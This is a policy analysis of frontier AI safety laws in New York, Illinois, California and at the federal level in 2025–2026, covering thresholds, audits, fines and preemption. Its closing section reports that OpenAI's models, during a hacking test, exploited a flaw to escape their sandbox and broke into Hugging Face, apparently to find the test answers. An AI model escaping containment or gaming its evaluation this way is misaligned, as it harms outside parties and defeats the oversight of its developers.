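The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the amended law.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
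|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, plus some smaller models trained on their output | Above 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Unreasonable risk | Safeguards required; release banned | No equivalent rule |
| Theft of a model | Reportable if it shows a greater risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
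| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office that can make rules; attorney general sues |
| Audits and whistleblower protection | None | None |

The new definitions reduced some developers' duties and brought other developers under the law. The June text would have imposed every duty on a start-up that had spent $300 million on computing but earned only $20 million a year. Under the amended law, that start-up has only the basic duties that California gives smaller frontier developers, with no fine for neglecting them. The amended law also extends those basic duties to developers that pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, whom the June text left out.

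One of Lapowsky's sources complained that the rewrite "let China off the hook" because it dropped a clause on distillation, the training of a small model on a larger one's output. Lawmakers had aimed the clause at companies like DeepSeek, but it might not have covered DeepSeek itself. The June text placed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on the final training runs of frontier models. A company spending about $6 million a model would have had to train 17 of them to pass that threshold.

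The San Francisco Public Press calculated that the provisions New York took from California match the original by about 95% and called the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. It also noted that New York's faster deadline now applies to fewer incidents. As in California, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model until somebody has been hurt. But New York also copied California's duty to report some cases of deception by a model even if they cause no injury, so the newspaper went too far in suggesting that almost every report must wait for harm.

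The office in New York's Department of Financial Services could make the state's law stricter than California's over time, because it can require developers to report or publish more, including by sending it their full frameworks. Large developers must register every two years, name their major owners and share the cost of running the office. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that California's law has no such registration. New York has therefore built more of what Bradford calls regulatory capacity than California has.

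Governor Hochul announced the AI oversight office's first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the law was due to start, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). She also said that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" to shut a model down. The office's rulemaking power mainly concerns information, so a shutdown duty would probably need a new law. In November the office opened registration, and the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

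### Why Hochul chose California's text

In her signing memo, Hochul justified the changes by objecting that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That is a fair criticism of the ban on unreasonable risk, since the bill did not define how much risk was unreasonable. But it does not explain why she cut the fines by 90% or exempted developers with little revenue from the main duties, because the bill's rules on fines and coverage were already specific.

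Donations may have influenced Hochul, but they came from both sides. Bores hosted a fundraiser that brought her campaign nearly $250,000, and the San Francisco Public Press reports that Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with help from a major backer of the political fund Leading the Future. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that the fund had frightened her. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions.

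The industry's advertisements made the competitiveness argument, warning about lost jobs and China, but its practical request to Hochul was for the same text as California. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step away from "patchwork policy". A company can want uniform rules without threatening to leave, and leaving would have helped little because the RAISE Act covers any model that operates even partly in New York, wherever its developer is based.

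California's dilution of its own rules helped weaken New York's law too, even though New York's legislature had voted for stricter rules. The request for uniformity led to lighter rules because California had already enacted a lighter text. Companies could also have had uniformity under stricter rules, either by asking New York to copy SB 1047 if Newsom had signed it, or by applying New York's stricter rules everywhere in 2025.

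The developers lobbied as companies do in Vogel's California effect, but with the opposite aim. They already had to follow SB 53, and they promoted it to avoid a stricter law.

### Lock-in or shared authors

In CSIS's comparison of frontier laws, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta suggest that the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect". Once California had a text that both its governor and much of the industry could accept, other states moved quickly toward it. They cite New York and a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, which adopted SB 53's revenue threshold and made outside audits optional. The bill had not passed when they finished their analysis in June 2026.

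They also argue that frontier rules in general are similar partly because the same people and companies helped shape many of them. Besides Yoshua Bengio, they name Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the experts' report for Newsom and was vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted Europe's code of practice. State lawmakers coordinated their bills, and only a handful of firms could build frontier models, so lawmakers everywhere heard from the same firms. The threshold of 10^26 operations also had a common source, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Caroli and Mehta conclude that the rules evolved together and that Europe did not simply export its model.

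Transformer's reporting supports this account for New York. Bores gave leading AI companies an early draft about a year before Hochul's decision and another before he introduced the bill, and some replied in detail.

Shared authors can explain why New York's June text already resembled a Californian bill, with the same compute threshold and a published safety protocol. They cannot easily explain the December changes, because the same people and companies had been involved in June, when the text was much stricter. Newsom signed SB 53 between June and December, and New York's nearly verbatim copying of it is strong evidence that the signing influenced the changes.

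Lock-in does not explain everything New York gave up. Lawmakers dropped audits from the RAISE Act before the June vote, although CSIS places the removal in the signed version. California added audits to SB 53 only in July and removed them by early September, so New York could not have been copying that removal. Lawmakers in the two states more likely gave way to similar objections. New York's rewritten act also lacks the whistleblower protection in SB 53, so lawmakers did not copy all of California's text.

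Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". New York went beyond SB 53 on reporting deadlines and oversight, but not on developers' main duties. Illinois provided stronger evidence for his claim seven months later, when it added audits.

### Illinois requires audits

Illinois lawmakers announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026 as part of a package of eight AI bills. The Senate passed it eight days later by 52 votes to 5, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Springfield Business Journal reported that he called for states to lead on standards because Congress had not acted.

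The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its definitions from California, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Like New York, it requires incident reports within 72 hours and registration with the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it does not require large developers to have a safety framework until a year later. This delay has little effect because California already requires one.

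The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer must hire an auditor every year. The act sets no deadline for finishing the work, so a developer that hired its first auditor in December 2028 might publish nothing until well into 2029. Even so, the audits start two years earlier than those in the July 2025 version of SB 53.

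The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. The state does not license or approve auditors. The fee may not depend on the audit's result, but a developer that dislikes a critical report can hire a different auditor the next year, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

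Under the Illinois act, the auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, public reports, internal use and false statements. The auditor must describe any material failure and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for compliance have enough authority. It can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The audit need not cover incident reporting, because that falls under a different section of the act.

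The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, and does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. If a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons and skips the test for one model, the auditor should record a failure. But if the framework promised only a brief, easy test and the developer ran it, the auditor could find full compliance. The July version of SB 53 would at least have required auditors to identify vague promises, and SB 1047 would have required them to assess whether the developer took reasonable care.

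Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify what it removed. State officials also receive a redacted copy, and the act gives them no clear right to demand the full one. The public will learn what the auditor called each failure only if the developer cannot justify redacting it.

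A developer that skips the audit risks a fine. The version of the bill that passed the Senate, published on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* page, set the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If each missed audit counted as one violation, a company that skipped the audit five years in a row would owe at most $13 million. As with SB 53, bad publicity would probably deter a large developer more than the fine.

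Caroli and Mehta worry that duties on evaluators and possible penalties could discourage independent researchers from testing models. This risk seems small under the Senate's text, because only large developers could be fined and the audit rules apply to firms that developers hire, not to researchers who test models on their own initiative.

The final act also protects any employee who reports a violation in good faith, while SB 53's special protection covers only staff who manage safety risks. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own rules only if that standard requires independent audits at least about as strict as the state's.

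### Why audits passed in Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said the bill would write into law several practices that leading laboratories already followed voluntarily. CNHI reported that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to help create a "de facto" national standard. The politics of AI risk had shifted that spring, after Anthropic decided its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release.

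This support makes Illinois a poor test of whether a state can impose audits against the industry's wishes. It is better evidence against the claim that audits are unworkable, because two of the developers that would have to pay for them judged the cost acceptable, as Anthropic had done with SB 1047 in 2024. They may also have expected the audits to burden less careful rivals more, or been willing to accept another requirement in return for a law that other states could copy.

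### California's rules for auditors

California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. In its 2025 version, AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and follow rules on independence. SB 813 would then have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers that chose to seek a certificate would have gained some protection in injury lawsuits. Neither bill originally imposed a duty on frontier developers to hire an auditor.

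If the 2026 texts kept that design, California has begun to regulate auditors without restoring the audits it removed from SB 53. Such rules could still help Illinois, which relies on auditors but has no system for approving them. They would also address an old objection to compulsory audits, that too few people are qualified to do them.

### What a smaller market can restore

Illinois has just under 4% of the American population, so a developer that earns $10 billion a year in the United States might earn about $370 million there. If an audit cost $5 million, a hypothetical figure, the developer would lose far more by leaving Illinois than by complying. The choice is closer for a developer that only just passes the $500 million revenue threshold. If all its customers were in the United States and its profit margin were 20%, it would make about $3.7 million in profit in Illinois, less than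 the audit would cost.

For the developers that stay, the audit has effects well beyond Illinois. A company is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state, so an auditor in Illinois will usually be checking the same framework that Californians and New Yorkers rely on. The audit report is public, so it could also help other states enforce their laws. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer can be fined for breaking its framework, but neither law provides for an auditor to find violations. If an Illinois audit exposed one, the company could face a fine of up to $1 million in each of the three states.

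A ban on releasing dangerous models is harder for a small market to restore. A developer could obey New York's original ban by withholding a model from customers there and selling it everywhere else, which in Siegmann and Anderljung's terms is an inexpensive late fork. The ban would then give New Yorkers little protection, because someone in another state could still use the model to attack them. To avoid a ban in California the same way, a developer would have to give up a much larger group of customers.

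Illinois has restored part of the checking that California removed, but no state has restored the requirements that SB 1047 would have set for the models themselves. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, so Congress has time to override them before any auditor reports.

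## Federal attempts to override state laws (2025 to November 2026)

Congress can weaken California's AI rules without the state legislature's consent. Republican leaders first tried in 2025 with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, members of both parties proposed federal safety rules, most of which would still override state law. Congress had passed none of these proposals by the end of November 2026.

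### How an override works

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state cannot enforce a rule that Congress has preempted. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject it has not regulated itself. Bradford treats strictness as a political choice made within a large market. That account fits the European Union, which has no legislature above it, better than California, which can keep a strict rule only as long as Congress does not preempt it.

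A federal override would have the same effect on developers as California loosening its own law. But smaller states could not make up the difference, because the override would bind them too. Illinois was able to do so when it added the audits California had dropped.

The threat of an override can weaken a bill even if Congress never acts. Suppose lawmakers value a strict law at 10 and a milder one at 6, and they expect a 50% chance that Congress overrides the strict law and a 10% chance that it overrides the milder one. The strict law is then worth 5 to them (10 × 0.5) and the milder one 5.4 (6 × 0.9), so they pass the milder one. But if Congress is equally likely to override either law, the strict one is worth more unless an override is certain.

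### The moratorium of 2025

The House passed the budget bill with the moratorium in May 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to develop or use. The moratorium did not replace state safety duties with federal ones. If it had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, and no federal law would have required developers to publish a safety framework.

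Negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years before the Senate removed it on 1 July. Fewer senators supported state rules than voted to remove the moratorium. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed it, voted for removal after a compromise collapsed, and a year later he was negotiating another override of state laws.

Supporters of preemption kept trying to override state laws. In September 2025 the House held a hearing with the choice "a nationwide strategy or Californication" in its title, using a hostile name for the California effect. In *Kevin Frazier Testimony*, Frazier cited threats to national security and economic stability when he discussed who should regulate frontier models, and drew on Hamilton's and Madison's criticisms of the weak national government that preceded the Constitution. In December, Republican leaders dropped an attempt to attach preemption to the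 annual defense bill.

### The executive order and the White House recommendations

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, used lawsuits and federal funding to put pressure on states, because a president cannot repeal state laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states whose AI laws conflicted with the administration's policy, on grounds such as interference with interstate commerce. It also directed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous. For other grants, agencies could require states to promise not to enforce such laws during the funding period. EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025) noted that the order also called for legislation to preempt conflicting state laws, with an exception for child safety.

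The order's stated aim was American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The state law it criticized by name was Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems that make decisions about people, which is not a frontier law.

The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a plan to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over their own use of AI. They could no longer regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

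The administration made two separate arguments, one for uniform rules and one for a minimal burden. A minimal burden requires looser rules, but uniformity by itself does not, as the debate in New York showed. Uniformity would save frontier developers little because the three state laws are already so similar. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for companies that sell chatbots or hiring tools, whose duties differ more from state to state.

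In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised most of those pigs. The task force could argue that rules on AI development burden interstate trade more heavily than the pork ban does, but after that ruling it could not win merely by showing that California's AI law affects companies in other states.

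### Whether states retreated

New York and Virginia narrowed frontier measures after the order, but there is little evidence that the order caused either change. New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, but Governor Hochul had sent lawmakers her rewrite two days before Trump signed the order. She may still have expected federal action. In Virginia, early versions of a 2026 bill would have created a licensing system for independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess developers' safety practices. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the enacted version only orders a study of the idea.

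Illinois, by contrast, enacted mandatory audits seven months after the order. Under its law, any federal substitute must also require audits, but that condition would not stop Congress from expressly overriding the state's audits, because federal law would prevail.

No court is known to have ruled on any of the three frontier laws. In October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed California, New York and Illinois as the states that had enacted them. But the order may have discouraged lawmakers from introducing other bills, which would leave little public evidence.

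### After Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, which made it harder for the administration to treat catastrophic risk as speculation. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews, in which certain frontier developers can share models with the government before public release so that officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks.

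These reviews examine the models themselves, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their own tests. But developers can legally refuse a review, so on the five measures of stringency, the arrangement added a form of checking without a duty or a penalty.

Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined binding safety rules with a three-year override of state laws on AI development. Mythos cannot fully explain the draft, because Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) called it "long-expected" and Trahan had already faced criticism over preemption.

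Later incidents added to the pressure. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders about "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. It asked for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits and a guarantee that states could go further. Congress had argued the year before mainly about whether states could regulate AI at all, but by September 2026 it was also arguing about what the federal government should require.

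### What the proposals would require and override

| Proposal | Duties and outside checks | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | None | Barred most AI regulation for ten years, later five |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Frameworks and incident reports; licensed assessors every six months | Court injunctions for violations | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
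| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks that meet federal minimums; yearly audits; licensed assessors for the largest developers | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce | Overrides duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care; who runs the tests is in dispute | Government can block a release; developer can go to court | Overrides state AI laws |
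| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Evaluators need no license | Government must first show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Frameworks, incident reports and outside checks | Emergency authority | States can set stricter rules |

The June draft copied much of its structure from state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's frontier rules closely track those of California, New York and Illinois, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. By then, the most demanding state bills had failed, while laws closer to what companies already did had passed. CSIS suggested that these state experiments could serve as a blueprint for Congress. California's retreat from SB 1047 therefore gave federal lawmakers, as well as other states, a less strict starting point.

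The federal texts then went beyond the state laws on auditing. Under the June draft, assessors would have judged whether a developer's measures were adequate to address catastrophic risk, as well as whether it complied with the law, while auditors in Illinois judge only compliance. The fines could also be larger, at up to $1 million per violation per day. If a developer failed to hire an auditor for 100 days and Illinois treated this as one first offense, the maximum fine would be $1 million, compared with $100 million under the June draft. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the federal penalties might be weaker, because a state could count several violations on the same day, but for a long-running failure, daily fines are likely to add up to far more.

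The sponsors defended the draft partly on competitiveness grounds. Obernolte wanted the United States to keep leading the world in AI. Trahan said the draft would meet AI's challenges "without smothering American innovation", and she wanted the country to set the global standard. If foreign lawmakers copied a federal law that was itself copied from California's, the California effect would have spread abroad through federal law.

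### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier rules in July as the FRONTIER Act. It has three tiers, the first of which places basic duties on any company above 10^26 operations. A large developer is one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years. A very large developer is one that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period. A start-up that spends heavily before it has many customers could face the main federal duties while still facing only the basic ones in California.

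*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would require very large developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization. The organization would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. Measures would be adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each.

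This test goes further than SB 53, which lets the developer decide what risk is acceptable. But the test allows more risk from a more valuable model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If its expected benefits are $20 billion, it passes, although many people would consider the danger unreasonable. The test also depends on probabilities that nobody can yet estimate reliably, a problem Lofgren raised about SB 1047.

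In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

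FRONTIER would let the government act first and defend its decision in court later, while Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, would require the government to persuade a court first. A model can do harm while the parties prepare their evidence, even if the court moves quickly. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

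The Senate draft is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of talks among Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could stop the release of certain unsafe models. If Congress passed such rules, a federal override could leave Californians with more protection than SB 53 provides. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

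### How much state law would fall

The June draft would have overridden any state law that specifically regulated the development of an AI model. Trahan's office confirmed that this included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on marking AI-generated content. The office described the state frontier laws as "federalized", but the draft makes no legal distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

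Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but wanted Congress to narrow the override and somewhat strengthen federal powers before passing it. In the FRONTIER Act, the sponsors narrowed the override after seven weeks of feedback, Capitol Releases reports, and gave the government emergency powers.

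But the FRONTIER Act's narrower override would last longer, because section 9 has no end date, while the June draft limited its override to three years. Officials could raise the Act's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them, and states could not fill the gap with their own rules on disclosure, audits or incident reports.

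Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas. The sponsors evidently meant this to include laws already in force, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets, though a state could argue that "new" protects existing laws. Because the bill would treat California's milder law no better than Illinois's stricter one, it gives states little reason to weaken their laws in the hope of avoiding an override.

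On a plain reading, section 9 would override the lighter laws that states have passed but not a stricter kind that California and New York gave up, a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Such a ban, like the one in SB 1047, is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A developer could still argue in court that it conflicted with the federal law as a whole.

State attorneys general could help enforce the FRONTIER Act. But if the federal attorney general sued a very large developer for breaching its assessment duties, a state could not start its own case over the same violations, and any case it had already started would pause. A president who opposed strict enforcement could use a weak federal case to delay a stronger state one.

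### A floor or a ceiling: a state audit under each

The FRONTIER Act would set both a floor and a ceiling in the areas it covers. States could not require less than the federal rule, and they could not require more, as they could if it were only a floor.

Suppose Congress requires a yearly audit of whether each large developer has followed its safety framework. Illinois then requires auditors to also judge whether the framework is good enough. If the federal law is a floor, the developer must satisfy both laws. It would probably hire one auditor to do both jobs, and customers in other states would benefit from the stricter check. If the federal law is a ceiling, Illinois could not enforce the extra requirement, and the developer could use an auditor who checked only compliance.

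The FRONTIER Act's assessments for very large developers would be stricter than Illinois's audits, so a federal ceiling need not lower standards when it takes effect. The loss would come later, when a state learned of a new danger and could not respond. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, made this argument about the June draft, describing state legislatures as a backstop when Congress stalls.

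A federal floor would also weaken the argument that strict rules make a state less competitive, because no state could attract developers with rules weaker than the federal minimum. A stricter state could still lose business, but only over the added cost of its rules beyond that minimum. Developers that want a single set of rules have a fair objection to a floor, since any large state could keep changing their obligations.

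On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer proposed a federal floor in their outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports and allow the government to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs, a California Democrat, calling the plan "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Republican, wanted Utah and other states to have room for their own safeguards. Her support shows that the defense of state power extends beyond Democrats and states with frontier laws.

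### A gap between the old rules and the new

An override of state laws can take effect much faster than the federal rules meant to replace them. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a federal system would need evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. If Congress preempted state laws before these were ready, developers could be subject to neither state nor federal rules for some time.

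If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, California could immediately lose the power to make developers publish their frameworks, because Section 9 gives no later starting date. The equivalent federal duty would begin a year later, on 1 January 2028. If the government licensed its first assessor that day, very large developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the middle of that year. Illinois's audits, due to begin in January 2028, would never start.

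Congress could avoid most of this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement applied. Developers would lose little, since they already have to comply with the state rules.

### After the midterm elections

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action in September. Cruz canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a weak measure on electricity costs as the only AI bill that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections.

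The November elections did not bring a federal frontier AI law much closer. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute that members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. He hoped this would lead to lighter rules. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a strict bill could pass only if many Republicans voted for it or the president changed his mind.

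Pending bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by then, Obernolte and Trahan will have to reintroduce it. In late November, Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer were still asking experts and committees for advice on the text of their bill.

Preemption remains the hardest point to settle. The president has ordered officials to sue states over their stricter laws, so he may not accept a bill that keeps them. A bill that overrides them will face opposition from the groups that wrote to the Senate in September asking Congress to let states go further. Even Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that endorsed the FRONTIER Act, signed that letter. If neither side compromises, the state laws will stay in force.

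## How the surviving rules bind developers in 2026

In 2026 officials could enforce frontier rules only in California and the European Union, because the main duties in New York and Illinois do not start until 2027. Neither loosened its rules for frontier models that year, but rules can weaken without being amended. A developer may rewrite the safety framework that the law requires it to follow, and a fixed compute threshold covers fewer capable models as developers learn to train them with less computing. The rules' strictness also depends heavily on how regulators respond to incidents such as the one in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

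### Rewriting the framework

SB 53 makes a large developer follow its own safety framework but leaves the contents almost entirely up to it. Many frameworks once included a promise to stop if a model became too dangerous, the nearest voluntary equivalent to SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitments to pause that had applied regardless of what its competitors did. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute index, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

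Competition makes a promise to pause unilaterally harder to keep than almost any other safety commitment, because a company that pauses loses customers to rivals that continue. Governments face a similar dilemma over strict laws, but a company can loosen its own rules without persuading a legislature.

SB 53 could not have prevented Anthropic's change. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or find the reasons convincing, and the law sets no minimum level of safety for frameworks. The duty to give reasons covers only the framework that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53, so if a promise to pause appears only in a separate voluntary policy, the developer can delete it without telling the state.

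Suppose a developer's framework promises a two-week test of whether a model can help with biological weapons before every release, and the developer wants to release a model on 1 March without it. If it skips the test and leaves the framework unchanged, it has broken its framework and risks a fine of up to $1 million under SB 53. If it removes the test from the framework on 28 February, it can release the same model without the test the next day and, on a plain reading of the law, publish its reasons as late as 30 March. Leaving the old version on its website in the meantime would carry some risk, because SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

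European developers can rewrite their frameworks too, and the code of practice lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. But Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods and to mitigate systemic risks, whatever they commit to in their frameworks. The AI Office could therefore object to a weakened framework even if the company followed it perfectly, an argument that California's attorney general has no equivalent for under SB 53.

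### Frontier models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 training operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) added that public estimates of their computing had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), quotes the company as writing that many of the models used "considerably less" and relays a clarification that the figure includes post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

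That clarification matters in California because SB 53 counts later training. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its first stage and 3 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26 and qualify as a frontier model. Anthropic's figure already includes the later stages, so counting them does not bring most of its 2026 models back under the law. The AI Act also counts cumulative training, but its threshold is a tenth of California's. The totals in this table are invented.

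| Total training operations | California, above 10^26 | EU, above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | Frontier model | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 6 × 10^25 | Outside the law | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 8 × 10^24 | Outside the law | Outside, unless the Commission designates it |

Anthropic probably remains subject to SB 53, because the law applies to any company that has trained even one model above the threshold, and "most" does not mean all. A commenter on the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Mythos was above the threshold and several of the company's Opus models were below it. But SB 53's model reports and incident duties apply only to frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish a report on a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, or tell the state if somebody stole it and people were hurt. Companies may publish such reports anyway, but nobody can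 fine them if they stop.

In Europe, the developer of the same model would have to meet every systemic-risk duty. "Considerably less" than 10^26 might mean less than 10^25 for some small models, though this is unlikely for frontier models.

How long the lower European threshold of 10^25 operations helps depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall below that threshold in just over two years. At a sixfold rate, it would take about 15 months. Developers often use these savings to train larger models, so the most capable models may stay above both the European and Californian thresholds, while models as dangerous as today's best would fall below them.

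California can change its threshold only by passing another law. In Europe, Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission can designate individual models in the meantime. In April, tens of models were close to crossing the threshold, which gave the Commission a reason to raise it to spare smaller companies. Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to lower it, and a single compute threshold cannot serve both purposes.

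Kaplan's article also discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would track a model's ability more closely than the amount of computing used to train it does. But, as Kaplan points out, it would miss whatever the model learned in reinforcement learning, where models gain much of their coding skill.

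Outsiders cannot easily tell which models a threshold covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* stated that no current model met California's threshold, while the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three did. If Kaplan is right about public estimates, the true number may be lower than three. Brookings' list of items in SB 53's public reports includes a model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not the computing used to train it. Brookings also says critics worry that companies will deliberately stay just under the threshold. Anthropic's models may be under it simply because the company's methods improved, which would also put them outside the law.

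### A hack that no one had to report

OpenAI's July accident began with a test of how well its models could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software libraries. KQED reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

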